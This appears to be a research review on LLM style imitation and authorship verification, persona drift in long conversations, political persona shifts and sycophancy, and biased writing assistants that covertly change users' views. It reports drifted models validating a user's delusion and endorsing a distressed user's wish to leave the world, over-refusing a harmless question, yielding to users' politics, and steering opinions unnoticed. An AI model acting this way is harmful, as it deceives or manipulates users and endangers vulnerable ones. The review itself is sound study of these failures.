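The kind of text also matters. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 everyday authors. Each time, the model received five samples of an author's writing and a neutral summary of another of the author's texts, and wrote a new version of that text from the summary. A verification model compared the new version with the original. Four of the six models also did the task without samples.

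| Kind of text | Passed verification, five samples | Passed verification, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

In the last column, which serves as a baseline for the others, a model that had never seen a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist more than nine times out of ten. It cannot have imitated a style it had not seen, so most of the score for news must come from the subject matter and from conventions that all news articles share. Journalists tend to cover the same subjects repeatedly, which makes topic a good clue to the author. The imitations passed more often than the verification model was right about genuine news articles (89%).

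Blogs were by far the hardest to imitate. They follow few conventions and vary a lot between writers, so a generic text is seldom close. Giving the models samples of the writer's work doubled the pass rate for blogs, but only to about one in five. Using ten samples instead of two made very little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text gave worse results, perhaps because a narrow set shows less of the writer's range.

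Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, obtained a different result for emails, even though both studies used messages by employees of the energy company Enron. They had GPT-4o imitate individual people's emails, text messages and tweets, and tested the imitations with six established verification methods. Each method gives a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the claimed author and negative if it favours somebody else. The great majority of the ratios were negative for all four kinds of prompt. The methods rejected imitation tweets most firmly and imitation emails least firmly.

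Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in design. Wang and colleagues had the model write about something the target author had written about, then compared the result with the author's own text. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one text by an unrelated person in each author's style, so the content gave no clue to the author's identity. They also hid most topic words from three of the six methods. Their result is therefore better evidence of whether GPT-4o had picked up a personal style.

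Some methods rejected the imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations. Because a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other people, so it was far from a perfect test of authorship.

Zeng and Nini trace part of the effect to vocabulary. In all three kinds of writing, GPT-4o's texts used a wider range of words than the target authors did, with less repetition. Gupta and Ishihara found the same lack of repetition in most of their models. The methods may therefore work partly by detecting machine writing in general, not just the absence of the claimed author's habits.

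### Training on one author's books

All these studies changed only the prompt, while *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

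The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the passage by the real author that both excerpts were based on.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. For style, the odds ratio among the writers was 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned models, which means the writers chose the AI text about 74% of the time, or at odds of about 2.9 to 1. The table converts all the results in this way.

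| Readers and question | Chose the AI text, prompting | Chose the AI text, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Expert readers clearly preferred the competing excerpts when the model was only prompted, but clearly preferred the model's excerpts after fine-tuning. On style, readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of text an author had published made no visible difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to fewer clichés and other stock habits, which the expert readers had disliked in the prompted texts.

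Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the second column is based on 30 pieces of AI writing. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (kappa for style was 0.26 after fine-tuning and 0.10 before). The human competitors were also imitating the authors. The models imitated an author better than these skilled writers did, but this does not mean that anyone would mistake the result for the author's own work.

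Copying is an unlikely cause of this result. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the original passages out of the training data, found no sentences in the AI excerpts copied from that data, and measured little overlap in wording between the excerpts and the originals. Copying is still a risk in general, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models fine-tuned on an author's books can reproduce long passages of books from their earlier training.

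In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), stronger activation steering brought a model's rewrites closer to a target author's style but further from the meaning of the original texts. At a moderate steering strength, the authorship score was 0.16 and the similarity in meaning was 0.91. At the strongest setting, the authorship score rose to 0.38, but the similarity in meaning fell to 0.30 and the model had largely stopped rewriting the text it was given.

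### Why readers accept what a measurement rejects

The readers in the fine-tuning study chose the closer of two imitations, while verification tests whether a text falls within the range of an author's own writing. On the Amazon review scale, for example, an imitation at 0.30 would beat one at 0.37, but both would fail verification because they are above the 0.265 threshold.

Readers and verification methods also rely on different evidence. In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while the expert writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Neither group counted how often an author writes "the" or "but", which nobody could do while reading. Verification methods draw heavily on such small habits, which writers seldom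 notice in themselves.

Zeng and Nini describe a murder case in which an imitation of a woman's writing style convinced people who expected to hear from her, but was detectable in a systematic comparison with her earlier emails. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in 2012 and sent emails in her name to family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists later found that he put them in different grammatical positions from hers.

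LLM judges, like people, seem to give too much weight to conspicuous features. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model imitate 50 bloggers and scored the results with both LUAR and an LLM judge. The judge listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked how many appeared in a text. When the imitating model worked from a written profile of the blogger's style, its texts showed 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts.

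If an imitation scores higher than the original on a test of likeness, the test is probably measuring something else. Sawant attributes the result to the profile and the judge's list being made the same way, by a model that reads the samples and names what stands out. The imitating model then puts all of these features into every text, whereas a real blogger leaves some out, for example by using no exclamation marks on some days. The lists were also unstable, and when the judge made a new one for the same blogger, it had little overlap with the first.

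LUAR's scores pointed to the opposite conclusion. Sawant reports them as similarities, so a higher score means a closer match. Two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and sets by different bloggers scored 0.626, but the imitations scored only 0.484 to 0.508 against their targets. They were less similar to the target blogger's posts than a random other blogger's posts would be. Across the 1,000 texts, the judge's scores and LUAR's were practically uncorrelated (0.013).

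The samples and profiles did have an effect. Imitations of the same blogger were more alike (0.932) than imitations of different bloggers (0.858), so the model gave each blogger a recognisable style, but each was a variation on the model's own style. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a similar result by O'Sullivan, in which GPT-4o's imitations of an author were consistent with one another but measurably different from the author's genuine texts. Someone who reads several such imitations in a row will find a consistent personality in them and may take that as a sign that the texts are genuine.

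It is still unclear whether imitations by fine-tuned models can pass verification methods as well as convince readers. Readers have been convinced mainly by fine-tuned models imitating famous novelists, while the imitations that failed verification came from prompted models imitating ordinary people. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) lists both missing tests as future work: asking people how well the imitations match, and measuring models fine-tuned on a single user.

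A deceptive message only has to convince its reader. Gupta and Ishihara point out that even the models that never passed their test may write well enough to fool the recipient. Most recipients do not compare a message with earlier ones, and readers of an invented identity on a forum have no genuine writing to compare it with.

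## Keeping a persona through a long conversation

Most of the tests so far stop after one or a few answers. A tutor, companion or game character has to keep the same persona for much longer, and persona drift is common. Kenneth Li and colleagues raised the problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), where an older model drifted significantly within eight rounds of one user message and one reply each. Two models talked to each other in their experiment, so the other speaker's influence could have added to the drift caused by the conversation's length.

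### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* avoided this problem by fixing the user's messages in advance. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role even if the user asked whether it was an AI. Each model also had the same conversations without a persona.

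Every conversation had more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half were interviews about the character, with questions about childhood, fears and favourite books. The other half consisted of everyday requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or help planning a four-day trip to Lyon.

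The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from the empty start to the full length, and asked the model the same test questions at each point: after 0 rounds, about 11, about 22 and so on. Its answers did not become part of the conversation, so one test could not affect the next. An LLM judge also rated the replies within the conversations for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role.

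| Measure | Interview about the character | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the replies in the conversation | Significantly lower only in the last rounds | Significantly lower from round 7, with no recovery |
| Personality scores | Moved towards the model without a persona | Moved further towards it |
| Questions about the character's life and expertise | Worse at every later point | Worse at every later point |
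| General tasks | Improved towards the level without a persona | Improved, then got worse |

The personality scores came from 44 interview questions about five broad traits, such as extraversion. As the conversations went on, the scores moved away from the character's reference profile and towards those the same model gets without a persona.

A program searched for word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the plain model's, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful hunter Gaston and "As an AI" for the plain model. It found 41% fewer such patterns after a full conversation than at the start. Larger models drifted less from their personas, but even the largest drifted significantly.

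The difference between the two kinds of conversation is less certain than the ratings suggest. A request for a recipe gives a model playing a vampire less opportunity to show the character than a question about his childhood, and some of the everyday requests, such as "Who made you?", invite it to answer as the assistant. The test questions make a fairer comparison because they were the same after both kinds of conversation. On these questions, everyday requests brought the personas significantly closer to the plain model's personality, but the distance from the character's own profile mostly did not differ significantly between the two kinds of conversation. Neither did the quality of answers about the character's life. Everyday requests probably speed up drift, though by less than a seven-round onset implies.

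Losing the persona also made the models better assistants in some ways. Models with personas did worse than the plain model on general tasks at first, much as professional roles made models worse at following exact rules, but they caught up during the interviews. They also became more likely to refuse harmful requests. A tutor told to teach only by asking questions could drift in the same way and start giving explanations, which would defeat the purpose of the lesson even if they were correct.

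The personas did not fully return to the default. In interviews, they also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. After 102 rounds as Juno MacGuff, a sharp-tongued teenager from a film, Gemini refused to answer where Minnie Mouse lives, while the model without a persona answered Toontown.

### Does the persona prompt lose the model's attention?

The usual explanation for drift is attention decay. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a relevance score *s* and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the persona prompt is

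share = Σ exp(s) over the prompt / Σ exp(s) over the whole text so far

If every token had the same attention score, a persona prompt of 200 tokens would get half the attention after 200 tokens of conversation, and 0.25% after 80,000. Real scores are very unequal, so a model can in principle keep attending to one important sentence. Li and colleagues offered attention decay as a hypothesis and proposed changing the model to reserve a minimum share of attention for the system prompt.

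Length alone does not explain several of the results. The longest conversations in *Persistent Personas?* were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long, well within what each model can read at once, so the persona prompt was still part of the input. Interviews and everyday requests also still differed when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens.

Attention decay also doesn't explain why a model that gradually stops sounding like a vampire starts sounding like an assistant instead of some other character. Under the persona selection model, a possible reason is that each plain answer already in the conversation would count as further evidence that the assistant is speaking.

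A failure in a real product shows how much the system prompt and the recent conversation each contribute to keeping a persona. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automatic "heartbeat" messages with instructions to check for tasks. One day in February 2026, the agent answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else, and denied that it could send messages on Discord, the service they were using.

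The software had been sending the persona prompt only when a session started, so on later turns the model received the whole conversation but no longer had the persona in its system prompt. When the software sent the prompt on every turn, the failure did not appear in any of 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the original conversation. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had gradually weakened the persona.

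In a controlled test, 37 of 40 sessions without the repeated prompt showed at least one failure, such as treating Paul as a third party or answering the user with the heartbeat code, compared with none of the 20 sessions with the prompt. Failures occurred after a single heartbeat and were no more likely after fifteen. When a conversation with a person, full of references to the persona, replaced the heartbeats, all 20 sessions kept the persona even without the prompt. This suggests that the history can sustain a persona for a while if it contains enough of that persona.

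The loss was also easy to miss, because in 13 of the 37 failed sessions the agent resumed normal conversation after the user contradicted it. In a later test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had apparently recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the prompt. The tests used one model and short sessions, so they don't rule out attention decay over a hundred rounds. Still, the results give developers a reason to check what their software sends on each turn before blaming the model.

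### How to find a persona inside a model

Researchers can also follow drift in a model's internal numbers, called activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues represented a character trait as a difference between two averages:

v = average activation in answers that show the trait − average activation in answers that do not

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, or activations, which averaged (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in frank ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first would give a flattery vector of (2, 0), so only the first number would matter for this trait. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, or stage of processing. To measure how strongly the trait is present, researchers multiply each current activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results, a calculation called a projection. Activation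 steering can strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method for whole characters. For each of their 275 roles, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. A judge discarded the answers in which the model did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They then defined the Assistant Axis as

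axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across all fully played roles

Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end of the axis, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other end. The axis seems to begin in pretraining. Adding it to base models made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose.

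### Which topics move the assistant

To see how topic affects drift, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. Another language model played the user, using five user profiles per area and 20 topics per profile. The tested models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, had no system prompt, so they started as the default assistant.

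The models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations. This pattern held in all three models tested and with each of the three models that played the user. The conversations had the same maximum length, so the difference is direct evidence that a persona's stability depends on the topic. Because there was no persona prompt, the drift cannot be caused by decaying attention to one.

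The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away. Messages in a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of everything before it.

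These results and the fading vampire probably have the same cause. Practical requests call for assistant-like behaviour, which reinforces the default persona and weakens any other. For an operator who wants a stable assistant, the main risk is therefore intimate and philosophical conversation, while a stable character is at risk from practical requests, such as those for recipes.

Drift away from the assistant persona can have serious effects. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Two conversations with simulated users show that such failures are possible, but not how often real users encounter them.

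### Activation capping

Activation capping limits how far a model can move from the assistant. Lu and colleagues replace the activations *h* at a layer with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering pushes on every token, whereas capping acts only when the model has gone too far.

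The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages. The capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion, and the capped Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

In a larger test with prompts meant to produce harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from the same tests. Other settings gave a worse trade-off between safety and ability.

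Like other forms of activation steering, capping is unavailable to people who use a model through an ordinary programming interface. It also protects only the default assistant. If a model were playing a vampire, capping would be more likely to weaken the character than to preserve it. One capped model still accepted an assigned role, but Lu and colleagues did not measure how capping affects fiction or legitimate role-play.

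Steering a model away from its default assistant persona makes it take on a role more fully. Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, its answer was the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. With moderate steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. Moderate steering might slow a model's return to its default persona in a long role-play, but the experiment tested only single answers.

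### Reminders

Anyone can repeat the persona prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with high or moderate ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student.

Every four turns, four LLM judges rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms of ADHD, for a total score between 0 and 54. The model was reminded of its persona either three times on a fixed schedule or, on an adaptive schedule, whenever the score had moved too far from its value at turn 4. The reminder was either the complete persona or two sentences telling the model to remember it.

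In another condition, a separate model compared each symptom's current rating with its starting value and wrote a specific correction. All reminders applied only to the student's next reply and then disappeared from the conversation.

| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
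| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Adaptive timing had no significant overall advantage and didn't save effort, since it typically triggered three to five reminders. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect for the student with moderate ADHD.

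The 87% figure covers only the period after turn 8, when the first reminder could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 19.9 points without reminders and by 7.7 with specific corrections, so the corrections reduced the decline by 61%. The published rates imply that the student without reminders lost about 8 of the 19.9 points between turns 4 and 8, so giving the first reminder after turn 4 might help more than improving a later one.

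The specific corrections also had an advantage over the other reminders, because the model that wrote them saw ratings for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. If the student had stopped showing distraction, the model could request it in the correction, and the score would rise whether or not the student became more believable as a person. Leins and colleagues treat this condition as exploratory. A fairer test would correct the persona on one set of traits and judge it on another.

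Some of the decline may reflect ordinary changes of topic rather than drift. A real student who has just described losing her homework may well start talking about her friends, and judges who see only the last four turns would then record fewer symptoms. There were no real conversations to compare against. Still, scores held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across those without one, so the effect of a reminder seems to wear off within a few turns. For now, the most practical remedy for someone who can change only the prompt is to repeat the full persona early and often.

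### Steering that changes with the situation

The software reapplies steering at every token, so it does not depend on the model remembering a prompt. But a fixed push may be too strong for one topic and too weak for another, so *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the push with the situation. Its method, IRIS, works on neurons, the individual units that make up part of each layer.

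The researchers first have a model answer questions on 30 topics, once prompted to show a high level of a trait and once a low level. A neuron counts as relevant to the trait on a topic if the share of tokens it is active on differs by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts. For a new question, IRIS finds the topics it most resembles in the model's internal representations. It then strengthens the neurons for those topics in proportion to the resemblance, and switches off neurons for the opposite trait on the closest topics.

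On new questions covering all 30 topics, Llama 3 8B steered with IRIS scored an average of 9.26 out of 10 for expressing the requested trait, compared with 9.09 when the same neurons were steered for every topic and 9.10 with a detailed prompt. Five people who ranked the answers put IRIS first 35% of the time and the detailed prompt first 29% of the time. The gains are small, partly because the alternatives already scored near the top of the scale. Wei and colleagues also report that expressing a trait more strongly sometimes made the model worse at following instructions. For example, a model steered to be closed-minded might refuse to engage with the question.

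The tests used single questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about drift. However, even with IRIS, a model steered towards anxiety sounded calmer than usual on questions about history and nostalgia. If a conversation turns to history, a character could therefore seem to have drifted when only the subject has changed.

### Agents that end up on the other side

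A persona's opinions can also change, even when it talks only with others who share them. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) gave two agents the same strong position on one of eight US political topics, such as gun control or healthcare, and had them exchange 20 short messages. Neither agent heard an opposing argument, so neither had a reason to change its mind. The study ran 50 such conversations for each side of each topic, using nine models from 2023 and 2024.

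Agents with conservative personas often wrote messages that supported the liberal position, while agents with liberal personas supported the conservative position much less often. In conversations about climate change between conservative agents running on a version of Mixtral, at least one agent supported the liberal position 92% of the time. The figure was 96% for groups of five and 86% for groups of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play the conservative personas at all.

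When the researchers instead asked individual agents how far they agreed with a statement, most models gave the answers their personas required. A questionnaire can therefore miss a change that appears in conversation. In several set-ups only one of the two agents changed sides, so imitation of the partner cannot explain the first change. The direction of the change matches the 2024 steering study, in which fine-tuned models took on some liberal stances more easily. A return to the default assistant's own leanings would produce a change in that direction.

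The design makes the shifts look larger. A language model classified the stance of each message, and whenever it detected a change, the software rewrote the agent's system prompt to match the new opinion. A single out-of-character message or classification error could therefore cause a lasting change of opinion.

A conversation also counted as changed if a single message crossed to the other side. If the classifier put 1% of messages on the wrong side, 18% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one false change. In the Mixtral conversations, Coppolillo and colleagues detected shifts in 30% of the liberal pairs with a second classifier, but none with the first. Both classifiers detected shifts in more than 90% of the conservative pairs, so the finding that conservative pairs shifted more often is more reliable than the exact rates.

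### When the user disagrees

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used 450 policy questions to test whether models keep an explicit political persona when the user has other views. Five models took on a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and commented on a short news item. Some versions also described the user's political group in the system prompt, had the user argue for one side, or did both. Three LLM judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

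The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in scores for the position a model took, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved that position. Suppose a right-wing persona starts at +4 and a left-wing one at −4, and a left-wing user moves each 3 points to the left, to +1 and −7. The two personas are still 8 points apart, but the right-wing one has lost most of its original lean.

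The choice of model mattered far more. Without a persona, Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 10.3 points depending on whether the user argued for the right or the left, while Qwen3 32B's differed by 1.1. But a description of the user's political group, with no opinion stated, moved all 13 models in this part of the study, including those that resisted argument, towards the views they associated with that group.

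Fu and colleagues tested only one reply at a time. They suspect that a user who keeps pressing over several turns would move a model further, so a model that keeps its persona's position in this test could still give it up in a longer argument. The judges' scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on 100 responses), so the exact size of the shifts is uncertain. An operator who needs a debating opponent that will not give way should choose a model that resists pressure from users and test it over a full debate, since a more emphatic political label is unlikely to be enough.

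## Writing assistants that favour one side

Users can pull a model away from its assigned position by arguing with it, but a model can also influence users without arguing. Email programs and word processors offer to finish people's sentences, and the model that writes the suggestions may favour one side of a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call the possible result latent persuasion. The assistant makes some opinions easier to write than others, and people may come to hold the opinions they write.

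### How the assistant was steered

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had help from GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue that social media is either good or bad. About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion appeared in grey, which they could accept one word at a time by pressing the tab key.

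The steering worked like a persona prompt that contains only a stance. The software put a hidden line before the participant's text, asking for an explanation of why social media is good (or bad) for society. This kept the model on the assigned side until a participant argued strongly for the other, and then the model would continue the participant's argument. The author-mixture account predicts this, since several sentences criticising social media are good evidence that the author is a critic.

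The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence supporting the intended side. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported that side, and 8% were balanced. When the model finished a sentence the participant had begun, 62% of the resulting sentences supported the intended side.

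### Effects on the text and on the writer

A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided participants argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the assistants raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44% and of critical ones from 38% to about 55%.

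Paid participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the results partly support this. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the average post by 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants also did much of the writing themselves, composing 63% of their sentences alone and accepting only 11.5% whole from the assistant. About one in four accepted no suggestions.

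In a survey afterwards, 35% of the participants who had written unaided said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, while the effect on the posts was about 0.5. Anyone who read only the posts would therefore overestimate how far people had changed their minds.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most participants also denied that it had affected their argument.

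The study had no group with a neutral assistant, but the two assistants shifted people's attitudes in opposite directions, so merely using an assistant cannot explain the result. A greater weakness is that the researchers did not measure attitudes before the task. They asked people afterwards what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound, but the study can't show how far any one person's attitude shifted.

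### Five more issues

Several of the same researchers addressed this gap in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

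In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion of testing from 1 to 5, among questions on unrelated topics that disguised the study's purpose. People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its side than those who wrote unaided.

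Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range. An average shift of that size could mean that half the participants moved by one point, or that one in eight went from complete opposition to complete support. The second would matter far more in a referendum.

A third group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete. Their attitudes shifted less, so the arguments alone do not account for the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of it comes from people working the suggested views into their own writing. But the comparison also changed the timing, because inline suggestions returned at every pause, while participants could skim the list once and forget it.

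About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes also shifted. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the refusers would have started further than average from the assistant's position, and their initial views would be less likely to explain the shift.

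Dolan reports that in the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting by felons. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued with a constitutional argument for making the death penalty illegal. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group did not. The assistant took only one side on each topic, so the experiment can't show whether people would move equally far in either direction on the same issue.

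### Why the warnings may have failed

The second experiment also tested warnings by telling some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who had no warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

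The researchers had expected warnings to work because similar ones have helped against misinformation. Readers warned about misinformation can check whether a claim is false. But an argument that the death penalty is cruel may be sound, and the bias comes from leaving out arguments for the other side, which a general warning doesn't supply. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Warnings have helped in conversation, where disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence. Williams-Ceci suggests trying warnings alongside each suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

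### Judging suggestions before having ideas

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, propose an explanation of how the influence works. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed each of them while replaying the session on screen. From the interviews they derived a sequence of three steps:

1. A suggestion appears during a pause, when the writer is still thinking, and the writer starts reading it.
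2. The writer asks whether it is acceptable, which takes less effort than working out what to say.
3. The writer adapts the idea with personal examples and wording, or argues against it.

One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But they could only judge the ideas the assistant offered, and an assistant that suggests only harms can change the balance of an essay even if the writer agrees with every statement in it.

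This could also explain why people who accept none of the suggested text are still affected. Someone who rejects a sentence about online bullying may write about bullying anyway. Two of the interviewees said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to argue back, so the suggestions set the subject even without persuading them.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale by sorting the text from 1,291 writing sessions into 20 topics. In 462 of the sessions, people wrote without an assistant. All the sessions came from the 2023 experiment, so the analysis examines the earlier result more closely but does not independently confirm it. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text from people who used it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the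 essay by 3.97, and the odds that people wrote about it in their own words by 1.65.

Those two ratios overstate the influence on writers, because the assistant continued whatever the participant had written. Someone who had already begun writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, people with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did.

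The timing also fits the explanation. Participants with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that these participants spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues describe their evidence as not strictly causal, and it does not explain why attitudes change after writing. Dolan lists three possibilities raised by Williams-Ceci. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as they might infer another person's. Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when the survey begins. The third explanation most easily accounts for people who accepted no suggestions, because it requires only that they read them. If it is correct, the effect should also fade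 as the arguments become less fresh in memory.

### How long the effect lasts

No participants in these experiments took a follow-up survey. The 2023 participants answered in the same session as the writing task, and the gap of weeks in the 2026 study came before the task. The results therefore show that attitudes differ shortly after writing, but not whether the difference lasts until the next day, or whether daily use would strengthen it or make people resistant.

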